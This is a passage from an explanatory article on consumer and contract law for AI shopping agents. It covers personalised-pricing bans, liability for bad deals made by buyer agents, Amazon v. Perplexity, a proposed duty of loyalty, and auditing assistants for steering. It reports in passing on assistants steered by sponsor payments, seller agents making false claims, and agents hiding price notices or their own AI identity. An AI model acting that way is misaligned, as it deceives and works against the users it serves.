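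| New Jersey | Groceries and household supplies | No personalised prices, higher or lower, with narrow exceptions | Attorney general and shoppers | Starts August 2027 |
| New York City | Retailers and other businesses | No personalised prices, apart from genuine discounts | City consumer department | Council approved it on 12 November 2026 |

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A* requires the notice to read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The attorney general must prove that an algorithm used a consumer's data to set the price and that the notice was missing, but not that anyone lost money. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation. The attorney general must first send a warning with a deadline, and can go to court only if the company continues the violation. Maryland's attorney general must likewise give a company 45 days to fix a violation. A seller can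 therefore use personal data unlawfully until someone notices, then stop without paying a penalty under either law.

The New York law took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect* (2025). MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* (2025) reports that a judge had upheld it before then. The law defines personal data as anything that could reasonably be linked to a specific consumer or device, which seems broad enough to include a budget that a shop infers from a customer's chat. It is less clear how the law works when software does the shopping. The notice must be easily visible and understandable to the average consumer, but a buyer agent may read it and never mention it to the user.

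The bans treat selective discounts differently. Suppose a grocer wants to charge Ada $100 for something and Ben $60. It could set the ordinary price at $100 and send Ben a $40 coupon. Maryland bans only the use of data to set a higher price, and it exempts promotional offers and temporary discounts, so the coupon may be legal there. In New Jersey, the discount would need public conditions that apply uniformly to a broad group, such as all students. The grocer could still offer student prices, but it couldn't choose coupon recipients by their estimated willingness to pay.

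New Jersey is also the first of these states to let shoppers sue. They can seek three times their loss, but FPF notes that it is unclear how a court would calculate it. Ada's loss would be $40 if the court compared her price with the grocer's best single price of $60, but $60 if it used the $40 price that another customer paid.

More laws may follow. New York's legislature passed a broader ban in June 2026, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, or the seller's profits if those are greater. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Midyear Personalized Pricing Roundup*. She had not signed it by mid-November. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill on personalised prices and wages. California's bill passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote, according to Gizmodo's *California's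 Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*. DLA Piper (2026) reports that in March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", which could affect some of these rules.

### A buyer agent agrees to a bad deal

Suppose a buyer agent agrees to pay $120 for a kettle that other shops sell for $55. In most of the United States, the buyer probably has to pay. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms. A federal law on electronic signatures also recognises such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds.

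The uniform act lets a person undo some mistakes made while dealing with a seller's automated system, such as ordering 100 kettles instead of 10, if the system gave no chance to correct them. But the act refers to an error by the individual, so it may not cover an error by the individual's software. A secret spending limit also may not protect a buyer whose agent exceeds it. When the agent is human, a seller can usually enforce the deal if the buyer's conduct gave the seller good reason to think the agent had authority. Courts have not yet settled how far this rule applies to AI agents.

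A case from Singapore shows how hard it can be to undo a trade made by software. In 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market rate, in favour of a trader called B2C2. Quoine cancelled the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that this broke its contract with B2C2. Quoine could have justified the cancellation if B2C2 had known that the other side was mistaken. The programs had no knowledge, so the court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and found that the programmer was unaware of any such mistake. That approach suits a program that follows fixed instructions, but it is harder to apply to a language model, whose developer may never have considered the price of the item being sold.

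If the seller's agent lied, the buyer can use the rules on false statements. If it only bargained better, a high price alone is rarely enough to undo the contract. Consumers in the EU and the UK can also withdraw from most online purchases of goods within 14 days without giving a reason. But they have to notice a bad deal in time, and participants in Anthropic's office market barely noticed which of their agents had done badly.

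The buyer might instead make a claim against the company that supplied the agent. The buyer would have to show that the company broke a promise or was careless, and the company's terms of service may limit what it owes. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, cover software but not purely financial losses such as overpaying for a kettle.

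The most important American decision on buyer agents so far is *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It concerns access to a shop rather than a bad purchase. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon in the user's account. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out, and complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent. Doing so would have let Amazon block it.

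Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. It had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had accessed its computers without authorisation. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a district court granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though its customers had.

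The Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction on 4 August. It held that, on the evidence so far, the user rather than Perplexity accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. The court was also wary of Amazon's reading of the law because that reading could have made ordinary users criminally liable. Amazon had argued that the assistant might damage the company's reputation with shoppers by failing to choose the best price or product. The judges found this harm rather abstract and doubted how far it would be Amazon's problem when customers had chosen to use the assistant.

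For now, this decision keeps one legal route to blocking buyer agents closed, but it does not give the agents a right to enter. The case has gone back to the district court, and Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. A company with more control over its agent might get a different result. The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does.

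Both courts treated the software as a tool of whoever used it. In *Moffatt*, that made the airline answerable to its customer. If courts extend the same reasoning to purchases, a buyer will be answerable for a buyer agent's bad deals, even though a buyer is far less able to test an agent than an airline is to test a chatbot.

### A duty of loyalty

Some lawyers and researchers want the company behind an assistant to owe its users more than honesty. Lawyers, trustees and investment advisers are fiduciaries, meaning they must put a client's interests before their own. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that assistants should meet the same standard when their design leads people to treat them as trusted advisers. In practice, the duty would fall on the companies that build and run them.

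Under this proposal, an assistant with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, remove it or decline to advise. For example, if payday lenders had funded the platform, the assistant would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans. It also could not share or use what people tell it in ways that harm them. In shopping, a strict version would forbid an operator from recommending the more expensive vacuum cleaner to someone who would be worse off buying it, slanting its questions to favour a sponsor, or passing a shopper's budget to a seller.

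The duty's effect would depend on whether disclosure is enough to satisfy it. If it is, an operator could add a label and keep steering users. A duty that also bans favouring a sponsor at the user's expense would have more effect.

Erickson suggests requiring disclosure whenever a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised. Critics may object that this standard is too vague, and Erickson admits that no universal standard exists. It is also often unclear what is best for a user, who may want a cheap kettle today or one that lasts ten years. A strict reading could make assistants overbearing, so that they refuse to recommend a vape to an adult who has asked for one. Erickson answers that an adviser can warn people and still respect their choice. For shopping, a narrower duty not to let payment affect recommendations would avoid much of this difficulty, because nobody would have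 to decide which kettle is best.

Another objection is cost. Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices could have made the same complaint, yet they operate under such duties. This shows the duty is possible, but lawyers charge clients for the time it takes, while many people use assistants for free.

The most serious difficulty is advertising, which pays for much of that free use. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a similar objection in 2019 to an earlier proposal to make online platforms fiduciaries. They doubted that a company could be loyal to users while its business depended on advertising and its directors owed duties to shareholders. Stocker and Lehr expect the pressure to grow, because advertisers pay to reach people and may shift their budgets to influencing agents if people stop visiting websites. A duty of loyalty could still allow ads beside an answer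 if they did not affect the answer, which is what OpenAI has promised for ChatGPT. It would rule out selling influence over the advice, and some free services might disappear or start to charge as a result.

### Proof when every buyer sees a different conversation

Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Unlike a misleading poster, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot's false claim may appear in only one conversation. The buyer may not have saved it, and asking again may produce a different answer.

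A transcript is usually enough to prove a false statement. Proving the other kinds of misconduct requires more evidence, which the table lists.

| Case | What a transcript leaves out | Records that would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement by a seller agent | Whether the claim was true, and what the seller knew | Product data, test results and complaints |
| Hidden commission | Whether a payment influenced the advice | Payments by product, the operator's instructions, and the products the assistant considered |
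| Personalised price | What others paid, and why | Prices shown to other buyers at the same time, and the data behind each |
| Bad deal by a buyer agent | Which offers the agent missed or refused | The user's instructions and every offer the agent received |

In most of these cases, the company holds the missing records. ConsumerAffairs' *Algorithmic pricing law takes effect in New York* advises shppers to take screenshots of differing prices and note the time and device. These screenshots can justify a complaint, but a random price test could also show different prices on two phones, and that would not break New York's law.

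Steering is even harder to prove from a single conversation. Suppose an honest assistant recommends a certain brand to 20% of shoppers, and a steered one recommends it to 30%. If someone initially thinks there is a one-in-four chance that an assistant is steered, seeing it recommend the brand once should raise that estimate only to one in three. To detect such a difference reliably, an auditor would need about 290 conversations with the payment in place and another 290 without it. Outsiders can hold the first set, but only the operator can switch off the payment for the second.

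An operator could therefore keep enough information to rerun a conversation: the model version, its instructions, the products and prices it had access to, and a marker for each sponsor. An independent auditor could then rerun many saved conversations with and without the sponsorship and compare the recommendations. The auditor could test prices the same way, by removing the shopper's personal data and checking whether the price changes. When the assistant chose what to ask, the auditor would also have to simulate the shopper's replies, which would make the result less certain.

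No general rule seems to require AI shopping assistants to keep records. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for systems it classes as high-risk, which don't include ordinary shopping assistants. The CMA tells businesses that someone with suitable experience should regularly review their agents' exchanges with customers, but doesn't specify what to record or for how long. Stocker and Lehr argue that rules for AI agents cannot work without a way to measure how well agents bargain and whose interests they serve.

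Courts and regulators can give companies a reason to keep records by counting missing records against them. When Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, the Civil Resolution Tribunal assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets courts and authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims and treat the claims as false if the trader provides none. Regulators can also ask for records before they have a case. Smalley reports that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data in setting prices and pay.

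Keeping every conversation would create its own risk, since a shopper's chats reveal a lot about what that person would pay. A law that requires logs would have to limit how long companies keep them and forbid using them for pricing or advertising. An outside body could hold the logs instead, so that the company's sales staff could not access them.
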